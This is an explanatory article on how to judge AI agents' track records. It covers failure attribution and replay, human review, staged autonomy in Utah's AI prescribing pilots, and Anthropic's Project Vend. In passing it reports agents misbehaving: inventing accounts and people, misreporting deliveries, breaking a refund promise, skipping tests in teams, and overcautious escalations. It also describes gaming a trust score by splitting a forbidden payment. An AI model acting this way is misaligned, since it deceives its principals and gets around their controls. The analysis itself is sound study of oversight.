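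The clerk can confirm this with a *replay*, which runs the episode again with one component changed. With payments switched off, the clerk gives the agent the same request 20 times with the old table and 20 times with the new one. If the agent offers $180 every time with the old table and $240 every time with the new one, the table caused the difference. If a different model also offers $180 with the old table, replacing the model would not have helped.

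The agent may still share the blame. If the customer had attached a receipt for $240, a careful agent would have noticed the conflict. The clerk can record the table as the origin of the error and the receipt as a missed chance to catch it.

The airline should keep such cases in the overall failure rate, because customers received the wrong amount of money. It can also calculate a separate rate for failures that began with the agent. If 30 of a month's 360 failures came from the table, the overall rate is 3% and the agent's rate is 2.75%. Someone other than the agent's supplier should decide what caused each failure, since the supplier has a reason to blame the tools.

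### A lost supplier, without a single cause

The general assistant's failures can be much harder to trace. Suppose the small firm loses its steel supplier after six weeks:

- **Week 1:** The owner tells the assistant to cut the cost of materials by 10%, without mentioning that the workshop depends on this supplier.
- **Week 2:** The assistant hands the price comparison to another company's research agent, which leaves out delivery times.
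- **Week 3:** The assistant drafts an email demanding a lower price. The owner approves it along with eleven others in about a minute.
- **Week 4:** The supplier suggests a phone call, but the firm's mail software files the reply as advertising.
- **Week 5:** Having seen no answer, the assistant moves a third of the orders elsewhere.
- **Week 6:** The supplier gives its spare capacity to a larger customer and ends the contract.

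Tracing the events backwards leads to several causes rather than one faulty step. The assistant moved the orders because it missed the reply, it missed the reply because of the mail software, and it wrote the email because of the owner's instruction and an incomplete comparison. A clearer instruction, a slower approval or a working mail filter might have saved the contract, but the larger customer might have taken the supplier's capacity anyway.

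### Asking a model to name the agent and the step

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of tracing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error *decisive* if correcting it, with all earlier steps unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent 84 hours applying this definition to 184 failures by teams of agents, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them.

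The researchers then had GPT-4o name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake worked best for naming the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. A third method, which repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake, generally fell between the other two. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods' accuracy in naming the step was close to 0%.

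The totals were more reliable than the individual answers. For one team of agents, all three methods correctly identified which member made decisive errors most often. An airline could use such a method to find its weakest component, even if it couldn't trust the method's explanation of any particular refund.

Newer models and methods have improved on these results, but they are still not reliable enough to settle individual cases. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failures, averaging 156 steps each, for *LongRCA Bench*. Their best method picks out suspicious steps, retrieves the original text, and checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the error. It named the right step in 24.1% of cases and the responsible role in 51.1%. Always naming the role most often at fault in each set of tasks would have identified the right role in 40.3%. *Structural Baselines Matter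 for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing methods for finding the step with a similarly simple baseline, because a guess based only on position in the log can do well.

People also disagree about where a failure began. When two annotators labelled the same failure for *LongRCA Bench*, they named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have several valid explanations. Their experts differed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases, sometimes because they had different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would let it start by writing code. Kim and colleagues keep every expert's label and rank the steps by how many experts chose them. A record-keeper could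 do the same for the lost supplier.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that extends the question to successful actions and refusals. The researchers divided 1,351 logs into components, such as a user's message or a tool call with its result, and labelled the main cause of one action in each log. They tested two automatic methods of finding that cause. The first revealed the log one component at a time and measured how much more likely each addition made the action. It ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of cases. The second removed one component at a time and measured how much less likely the action became. It ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7% of cases.

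For unsafe actions, removing components identified the cause 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 36.8% of the time when anything came between them. Most of these logs are short. Average lengths in the different groups range from 7 to 22 components, and the cause is on average less than four components before the action, so six weeks of emails would be a much harder test.

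A question about one specific aspect of an action may be easier to answer than a broader one. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,396 such questions. If an agent cancels a reservation, "Which policy governed this?" leads to a rule, while a question about the reservation number leads to the customer's message. Other questions are about how a failure spread or what led to unsafe behaviour.

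Their method uses three small models to estimate which parts of the log most affected the aspect in question. If they disagree about the most likely source, another model chooses among their leading candidates. On 1,041 test questions, the method found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the log directly. These percentages can't be compared with those from the other benchmarks, because the logs and questions differ. For the wrong refund, asking where the $180 came from would be more useful than asking who was to blame. Liu and colleagues warn that their traces describe evidence in the visible log and don't assign responsibility to individuals.

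### Replaying a failure step by step

Identifying the decisive step in a failure from the log alone requires guessing what would have happened if that step had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. A replay can test whether a step was a cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with a corrected version and reruns all the later steps. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, instead restores the situation before a step and lets the same agent decide again many times to see how often the failure recurs.

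Redoing an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later decision, so a harmless early step can look like the cause of a failure. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which redoing the decision still clearly reduces the chance of failure.

Joint causes need a different calculation. Suppose a wrong refund reaches the customer only if the price table is old and the clerk fails to notice. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so each seems 100% responsible. The *Shapley value* averages the effect of correcting each cause over every possible order of correction. Whichever cause is corrected first gets all the responsibility, so each averages half. In Shah's test on an artificial problem with two joint causes and an irrelevant step, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the causes and roughly 0 to the step.

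In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used replay to check models' explanations. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and measured its chance of success from each point. They also gave the logs to four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked each to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the step where the chance of success fell most. The researchers tested 95 of the steps the models named and found no drop in the chance of success at 64 of them.

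The agent's chance of success often dropped most when it adopted a wrong diagnosis while still reading files. The models tended to choose a later step as the decisive one, where the agent stated the diagnosis in full or acted on it. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for even half of the loss. The agent's chances declined gradually in these runs, so it is a mistake to ask for one decisive step.

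Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 reruns per failure to gather this evidence, and they could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried. Simulations suggested that even the full procedure would find the exact decisive step just 28% of the time.

The airline also has to use the original agent for these reruns. In the simulated household tasks in *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), two separate sets of replays with the original agent led to the same choice of step to repair in 62% of cases. Replays with two other models led to the same choice as the original agent's replays in 32% and 29% of cases.

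### Why replay weakens over long periods

A replay requires restoring the agent's surroundings, which is difficult even in a simulation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored several copies of each state and had a fixed program continue from there. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference. A tester should therefore run an unchanged replay first and compare it with the original episode.

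Nobody can restore the steel supplier to its state in week three. Its managers remember the first email, prices have changed, and the larger customer has signed a contract. Shah's method similarly excludes real tools with side effects, because rerunning an episode could send the emails or payments again.

The owner could simulate the supplier instead, but an early change can alter everything that follows. A gentler email might have led to a phone call in week four, and the assistant might then never have moved the orders. The log of weeks five and six would no longer apply, so the simulation would have to generate those weeks itself. If it had an independent 80% chance of predicting each of six exchanges correctly, it would get all six right about 26% of the time.

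Replaying a single decision is more practical. The owner can rerun the assistant 20 times on its inbox from week three, with sending switched off, and count how often it writes a demanding email. This would show whether the original email was typical of the assistant, but not whether it caused the firm to lose its supplier.

### When a person catches the mistakes

Human supervision is a *confounder* in a track record because a reader can mistake its effect on the outcomes for the agent's ability. If people catch and correct the agent's errors, the record describes the agent and its reviewers together.

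Suppose the refund agent makes an error in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. In 12,000 refunds, the agent makes 600 errors, the reviewer corrects 480, and 120 reach customers. The recorded failure rate is

5% × (1 − 0.80) = 1%

If the airline removes the reviewer because of this record, all 600 errors will reach customers, and the failure rate will rise to 5% even though the agent has not changed. The rate will also rise, to 2.5%, if the reviewer stays but starts to trust the agent and catches only half of its errors.

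Supervision can also reverse a comparison between agents. If a second agent errs in only 2% of cases but works without a reviewer, its recorded failure rate would be 2%, twice that of the first. An airline planning to drop human review would choose the wrong agent if it compared these two rates.

To recover both rates, the airline has to save what the agent proposed before anyone changed it. For each refund, the log needs:

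- the agent's proposed decision and amount;
- whether a person reviewed it, and for how long;
- what the person changed, and why;
- the final decision, with a separate label for whether the original proposal was correct.

The reason for a change matters because a clerk who rewrites a sentence may be acting on taste rather than correcting an error. Saving the agent's original version also shows when a reviewer changed a correct refund to a wrong one.

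Counting only the reviewer's corrections would give an error rate of 4% (480 out of 12,000), which leaves out the errors the reviewer missed. The airline can estimate those as it would for a model judge, by having a second person check a random 10% of the 11,520 refunds the reviewer left unchanged, without knowing what the reviewer decided. That person would find about 12 errors, which implies that the reviewer missed about 120. Adding the 480 corrections gives 600 errors, which matches the agent's 5% error rate and the reviewer's 80% catch rate. Because the sample contains only 12 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 4.5% to 5.8% for the agent and from 70% to 89% for the reviewer. Both estimates will be too favourable if the second person overlooks the same kinds of error as the reviewer.

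The general assistant's owner can't separate the two so neatly. If the owner rewrites an email in week three and the project succeeds, nobody knows how it would have ended with the original email. The owner can still count what happens to each proposal. If the assistant drafts 200 emails and the owner sends 170 unchanged, edits 22 and stops eight, those counts show how much the assistant relies on supervision. The owner should also count advice given before the assistant acted, which improves the result too and is easy to forget.

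### Teams of agents and bad instructions

A team can fail even when each agent does its part reasonably well. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 logs in which poor coordination and system design did as much harm as individual models' errors.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coding agents.

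The sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents than for programs built by single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An agent's record working alone is therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will perform, and a team's success on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

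The researchers attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. In the sepsis task, adjusting statistically for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the recommender task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A model labelled the behaviours knowing how each run had ended, so hindsight may have affected the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation from the log.

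Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to fix any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently. Even so, anyone keeping a record of a team should at least note which agent, if any, was responsible for the combined result.

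An agent can also cause harm by faithfully carrying out a bad instruction. In *LongRCA Bench*, if an instruction contains the decisive error and the recipient follows it without correcting it, the annotators mark the instruction as the root cause. They mark the recipient's step only if it adds a new error. In one software repair, the instruction specified a new component but not its connection to the function that needed it, so the annotators marked the instruction as the root cause.

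This rule helps find what needs fixing, but an agent that obeyed every harmful order could keep a clean record under it. The record should therefore show whether the agent had enough information to recognise the problem and the authority to stop or ask. If the airline's policy contains a wrong deadline and the agent has no other source, the error came from the policy. If the agent has read a notice correcting the deadline, it missed a chance to prevent the failure.

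The record should trace the loss of the supplier to both the owner's vague instruction and the incomplete price comparison. Whether the assistant should have asked more questions depends on what it knew. If earlier emails in its memory showed that only this supplier could deliver the steel on time, it had good reason to check with the owner before sending its demand.

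## Gathering evidence without taking too much risk

To find out how its refund agent performs without a reviewer, the airline eventually has to let it pay some refunds unreviewed. Most of the evidence that would justify giving an agent autonomy comes from trials like this, and any mistakes in the meantime harm customers. The airline can limit that harm by moving through several stages, each riskier and more informative than the one before.

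| Arrangement | Realism | Cost | Possible harm | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, with invented customers | Low | High to build, low per run | None to customers | Requests that nobody thought to invent |
| Shadow running, where the agent only records what it would do | Real requests, no real consequences | A clerk's full time plus the agent's | Very little, apart from exposing customers' data to the agent | How customers would have responded |
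| Acting with approval | Real consequences, but only for approved actions | Some of a clerk's time on every request | Delays, and errors the clerk misses | The results of blocked actions |
| Acting with later review | Nearly full | About the same clerk time, but nobody waits | Every error reaches a customer before anyone can correct it | Harm that neither the reviewer nor the customer notices |
| Acting with sampled checks | Full | A fraction of the clerk's time | Errors outside the sample can continue for a long time | Most individual outcomes, and rare errors |

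Shadow running suits refunds because most involve a single decision, and the airline can compare the agent's decision with the clerk's. The general assistant's jobs are as hard to shadow as they are to replay, because once the assistant would have sent a supplier a different email from the owner's, anyone comparing the two has to guess what would have happened next. If the assistant and the owner would make the same choice at 90% of steps, they would agree on all of the first 20 steps only about 12% of the time.

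The airline can decide how far to go at each stage by calculating how much it could lose:

expected loss = upper bound on the failure rate × number of episodes × loss per failure

Suppose clerks have approved 300 of the agent's proposed refunds, each below $100, and found no errors. The agent's failure rate is then probably below 1%. If it pays 1,000 more without approval, the expected loss is at most about 1% × 1,000 × $100 = $1,000. If those contain no errors either, the bound on the failure rate falls to 0.23%, and the agent can pay another 4,000 for an expected loss of at most about $900. The airline's expected loss at each stage stays roughly constant while the record grows. This works because no single refund can lose much more than its own value. The small firm's owner has no such limit to use for the assistant's emails, since one badly judged email could lose the firm its main supplier.

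### The results of blocked actions

When a person must approve an agent's actions, the agent's record doesn't show what would have happened if the rejected actions had gone ahead. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. A standard example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if the judge releases them.

Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay 1,000 illness claims, and a clerk blocks 40 because the medical certificates look forged. The airline later discovers that 10 of the 960 paid claims relied on forged certificates. If all 40 blocked claims were genuine, the agent would have made 10 bad payments without the clerk, a failure rate of 1%. If all 40 were forged, it would have made 50, a rate of 5%. Collecting more claims would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether the blocked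 claims were forged, rather than from chance.

A second clerk can check whether a proposed payment followed the policy, but the log may not show whether a certificate was forged. The airline might phone the doctors who supposedly signed the 40 certificates. It could also pay a few of the blocked claims, chosen at random, when the amounts are small, and accept the loss in return for the information. If clerks receive claims at random and some are stricter than others, the lenient clerks' approvals also show what happens when claims that the strict ones would have blocked are paid.

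These methods don't help much with the assistant's riskiest actions. If the owner stops it from threatening to leave a supplier, nobody can tell the owner what the supplier would have done, and sending one such email in ten at random would be reckless. The gap in the track record is therefore largest for the actions where the owner most needs evidence.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah uses this kind of staged approach. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant licensing agency can waive particular state rules for one company for up to a year while the office studies the product. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions there. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app scores a patient's acne from photographs taken at five angles and picks a treatment from a restricted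 list.

The pilot is narrow by design. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that it covers eight creams and gels and no pills. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says the system must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne, exclusions listed in the agreement as *hard stops*.

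Oversight loosens in three stages. The patient numbers come from HealthDay, and the last column assumes one prescription per patient and no objections from physicians.

| Stage | Patients | Review | 95% upper bound on the rate of objectionable prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | About 3% |
| 2 | Next 400 | A physician reviews each prescription afterwards, weekly | About 0.6%, counting all 500 |
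| 3 | Everyone after that | Physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10% | About 10% for one month, if the sample is 30 prescriptions |

The 0.6% depends on the system staying the same and on physicians being equally strict before and after a prescription goes out. They may be less strict afterwards, since objecting to a cream the patient has already used for four days achieves less. The third stage provides weak evidence about any single month, but samples from different months can be combined if nothing changes. The patient numbers are also slightly uncertain, because Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage would cover about 500 patients.

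Even if no problems appeared, a lot would remain unknown. Physicians' agreement shows that a prescription looked right to them, but it doesn't show whether the patient's skin improved. A severe reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The results would also apply only to adults, though Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13. He says that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could make common mistakes much less likely. But those cases may not show how new patients will photograph themselves or report their medical history.

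Nolla must miss no hard stops to advance, but only some patients will test them. If 10 of the first 100 patients have a condition that should trigger a hard stop, catching all 10 rules out only miss rates above about 26%. A tester could easily add more cases with invented patients, since the app's response to a declared pregnancy doesn't depend on whether the pregnancy is real.

Nolla can also pass despite some disagreements with physicians, because the state requires only 95% agreement. Legion Health, which uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions in another of the state's pilots, has to meet higher thresholds, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's comparison of its agreements. The table shows what each company would have proved by only just passing.

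| Stage | Cases | Agreement required | Disagreements allowed | 95% interval for the true disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval | 100 | At least 95% | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| Legion, approval | 250 | More than 98% | 4 | 0.6% to 4.0% |
| Legion, later review | 1,000 | More than 99% | 9 | 0.5% to 1.7% |

A system that physicians would disagree with 7% of the time has a 29% chance of passing Nolla's first stage. Nolla has the lowest threshold even though it is the company starting new treatments, but the threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake does. An unsuitable antidepressant could do far more damage than Nolla's treatments, whose most likely side effects, according to its chief executive, are redness, dryness and peeling.

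Utah had published no results from Nolla's pilot by early December 2026.

### Results from the earlier pilot

Doctronic's AI has renewed existing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. In May, the state published data from the first five months, when a physician still had to approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

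The 91% figure is the better one to use because second physicians saw only the cases the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. For a fair comparison, Doctronic would also have to send them a random sample of the renewals the first physician approved. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

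The selective labels problem also affects these results. The questioned renewals make up about 6.5% of all requests (9% of 72%). Nobody knows what would have happened if those patients had received their medicine without the extra information, and these are the cases that best distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one.

The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, updated about three months into the pilot, noted that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, and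 the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, the rate at which physicians agree with each other limits how high an agreement threshold can reasonably be set. Where two physicians agree on 91% of cases, a system could hardly reach 98% agreement unless reviewers habitually approved whatever it proposed. Psychiatric renewals may be more clear-cut than renewals of the 191 medicines on Doctronic's list, but the state should measure how often physicians agree with each other before it sets a threshold.

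### Tying permissions to the record

The Utah agreements contain three kinds of rule that an airline could copy.

**Thresholds.** An agent gains a permission once its record meets a set standard. Utah originally let Doctronic advance after 250 renewals of any kind. It now requires 250 renewals in each group of medicines, and each group advances separately, so renewing blood pressure tablets no longer helps Doctronic advance for antidepressants.

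**Promotion is slower than demotion.** To reduce supervision, a company has to collect hundreds of cases and then get the state's approval. But a severe adverse event, which the company must report within 24 hours, immediately returns the system to full physician review. This makes sense because unjustified autonomy can injure someone, which is worse than using some physicians' time on unnecessary supervision.

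Each agreement expires after at most 12 months, though the state can extend it twice. An airline could similarly count only the last 90 days of evidence, so that an agent would need a good recent record to keep its permissions.

Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, combines all three rules in a more general scheme. The document is an Internet-Draft, so it has no standing as a standard, and it expires in March 2027. The scheme calculates five scores from a tamper-evident log, each between 0 and 1:

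- *self-assessment*, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches whether the policy software allows its actions;
- *judgment*, or whether people's decisions show that the agent was right to ask for help;
- *effectiveness*, the share of sessions in which it reaches its goal;
- *precision*, or how rarely it has to undo its own actions;
- *adaptability*, the share of rejected actions that it follows with a successful new attempt.

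New agents start at a baseline score, which Sato recommends setting to 0.5. An operator can then require minimum scores for particular actions. In one example, an agent may reroute important network traffic only if it scores at least 0.80 for judgment, 0.70 for self-assessment, and 0.75 for both effectiveness and adaptability. Only a person can promote an agent, but operators may automate demotion. Scores drift back towards the baseline when the agent is inactive.

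Having humans decide promotions is sensible, but the score definitions have gaps. The judgment score covers only cases where the agent asked for help, so it doesn't change when the agent fails to escalate a case it should have. An agent could raise its adaptability score by splitting a forbidden $600 payment into two permitted payments of $300. If scores drift towards the baseline from both above and below, an agent with a judgment score of 0.3 could recover to 0.5 by doing nothing.

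### Why the rules fail in open-ended work

A threshold is reliable only if the work that earns a permission resembles the work it permits. Suppose the small firm's owner lets the assistant sign contracts after it completes 300 tasks without a mistake, and 280 of those tasks were orders for paper and screws. That record is almost irrelevant to contracts. Sato's routing example has the same weakness, since it doesn't specify what kind of work the scores must come from. The owner could follow Utah and require a separate record for each kind of task, but then the assistant would never qualify for most of them. It fills only a few vacancies a year, and it keeps getting tasks that don't fit any existing group.

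Strict promotion is practical only when episodes are plentiful. If an agent fails once in 200 episodes and needs 300 in a row without a failure to gain or regain a permission, it will need about 700 episodes on average. The refund agent would complete those in two days, but an assistant on week-long projects would take more than 13 years.

Fast demotion requires someone to notice the failure quickly. An airline can take away the refund agent's permission the morning after a bad payment. If the assistant hires an unsuitable bookkeeper, the owner may not find out for eight months. By then, the assistant may have been promoted twice and hired three more people. Demotion can also do damage if it interrupts a negotiation.

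Discarding old evidence creates a similar problem. A 90-day limit leaves the airline with 36,000 refunds but the assistant's owner with only about 12 weekly projects. Even if all 12 went well, the owner could rule out only failure rates above about 22%. If the owner keeps older evidence, most of it will come from a time when the assistant had different memories and tools.

The owner would do better to base permissions mainly on how much harm an action could do. The assistant could be allowed to spend up to $200 and draft any email without asking, but need approval to sign anything or to hire or dismiss anyone, however good its record. Its record could then justify small changes, such as a higher limit for stationery.

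### Privacy, workload, updates and hidden failures

Collecting this evidence creates other difficulties. Rao and colleagues based their NIST review partly on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that companies share too little information about data, model components and incidents, and that it is hard to expand monitoring quickly or to hire people who can do it. They had not settled how often to monitor, how much work to impose on users, or how to divide checking between software and people. These opinions come from people who do the work, so they are good evidence that the problems exist, but not of how common or serious each one is.

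The review divides monitoring into six kinds: whether a system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how it affects its users, security, compliance with rules, and wider effects on society. Utah's agreement rates mainly measure whether a system works as intended. A prescribing system could have a 99% agreement rate and still lead patients to stop seeing doctors who would have noticed other problems.

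**Privacy and trade secrets.** A detailed log makes a record easier to check, but it exposes information about the people and businesses in it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives different readers different amounts of detail. The company sends the state monthly counts, agreement rates and excerpts from randomly chosen cases, with patients' identities removed. State law may require officials to release some of these records, but officials classify the company's original application as protected.

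Removing names protects patients only if a reviewer can judge the case without knowing who it concerns, which is true of most prescription renewals. It is harder for acne, because a reviewer has to see the patient's face to check a severity score. The assistant's log would contain job applications and suppliers' prices, which the owner can't share with an outside auditor without permission. The owner could delete this material after a fixed period and keep only the labels, but couldn't then relabel old cases if a judge proved unreliable.

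Checking only a sample of an agent's decisions saves time but delays the discovery of rare faults. If a clerk needs three minutes to check a refund, checking all 400 each day takes 20 hours, and checking a tenth takes two. Suppose an update introduces an error that affects one refund in 1,000. Full review would find a case every two and a half days on average. With a 10% sample, it would take 25 days, during which about ten customers would receive the wrong amount. The airline can reduce the harm by checking every large refund and sampling only the small ones. The assistant's owner has too few jobs to sample, so it makes more sense to check a few important decisions within every job.

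Developers will want to change an agent in response to its track record, but changing it makes the record less relevant. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it too cautious. A less cautious version would approve some requests that the old one passed to a physician, possibly including some of the 69% that physicians thought it was right to escalate. Those requests should go back to the approval stage, while renewals that the change doesn't affect can stay at their current stage. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher cited by TechTarget, warns of a related problem, "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at first.

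The more a company's permissions depend on its record, the more it gains by concealing bad results. Suppose a return to full review would cost a company $50,000, and a concealed incident has a one in ten chance of coming to light. The company is better off hiding the incident unless getting caught would cost it more than $500,000. A company can also avoid learning about bad results, which doesn't require lying. Doctronic must report any harmful outcome of which it "becomes aware", so under that rule a company that never followed up with its patients would have less to report. Nolla checks in with patients weekly, which makes it less likely to miss harmful outcomes.

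Utah relies on several sources besides the companies for evidence. Doctronic must tell patients how to complain directly to the state, outside auditors examine logs with identities removed, and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The state also instructs companies to treat an escalation as the system working correctly, so they have no reason to discourage escalations.

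Publishing every incident would help patients choose between services, but it would also make each honest report more damaging to the company. American aviation partly solves this problem with a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that gives pilots limited protection from penalties when they promptly report their own unintentional violations. A state could similarly publish totals, keep individual reports confidential, and punish concealment much more severely than failure. The small firm's owner faces a milder version of the problem, because employees who expect blame whenever they approve one of the assistant's mistakes will stop recording those mistakes.

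## Existing records of open-ended agents, and splitting the work into checkable parts

Few people have published records of an agent doing open-ended work for weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, one of the fullest, describes an agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius chose the stock, looked for suppliers online, set prices and answered customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit, but it lost money.

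### One shop, observed once

Many of the agent's mistakes would be easy to label. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and it didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold for $15 online.

Other problems appeared only over several days. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion or how the agent recovered.

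How much evidence this month provides depends on what counts as an episode. If each sale is an episode, an analyst could calculate how often the agent sold at a loss. For questions about running a business over time, the whole month is closer to a single episode, because the agent kept notes and one customer's discount could encourage others to ask for the same. One such confusion in one month shows that this kind of failure can happen, but it is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one every 40 months to more than one a week.

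Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the business ran for several months and expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but a lot had changed at once. Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent software for tracking customers, a web browser and a constant display of what each item had cost. It also told the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added two more agents, one as chief executive and one to make custom merchandise. Customer behaviour changed too, as staff grew tired of pressing for discounts and moved on to other tricks.

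Anthropic counts the new procedures among the most effective changes, which is plausible because quoting prices without research had caused many of the earlier losses. But a single history isn't enough to separate the effect of the procedures from that of the better models or the less persistent customers. To separate them, Anthropic would have needed to run several shops side by side, each differing in one respect.

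How well the chief executive seems to have done also depends on which outcomes someone counts. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the chief executive.

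People also kept the business out of trouble. When a member of staff reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. Credit for the profits therefore belongs to both the agents and the people who helped them. This history supports the claim that agents with a great deal of human support can run such a shop for months, mostly without losing money, but not that they could do so alone or among customers who are trying harder to exploit them. Anthropic gave a copy of the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found creative ways to get free goods from it.

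### The same business in simulation

Andon Labs had already built a simulated version of this work, called Vending-Bench. In the original test (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Each model ran the business five times from the same starting point.

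Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. It had treated orders as delivered before they arrived, tried to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. Someone who saw only one run would have thought the model useless if it was the worst run, or been far too confident in it if it was the best. The owner of a real shop sees only one run and can't tell whether it was a lucky one.

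Five runs are still very few. If one of the five ends badly, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 4% to 62%. But a tester can do more runs, change one component at a time and repeat the comparison, none of which was possible in the San Francisco office.

The simulation is this repeatable because it leaves things out. In the original version, a formula determined how much customers bought at each price, so the simulation couldn't test one of the agent's main weaknesses in the real shop, which was that customers could talk it into discounts. Profit is also an incomplete label. Claude Opus 4.6 set a new record in early 2026 on the second version, which simulates a full year, but Andon Labs reported that the model had also promised a customer a refund and then not sent it.

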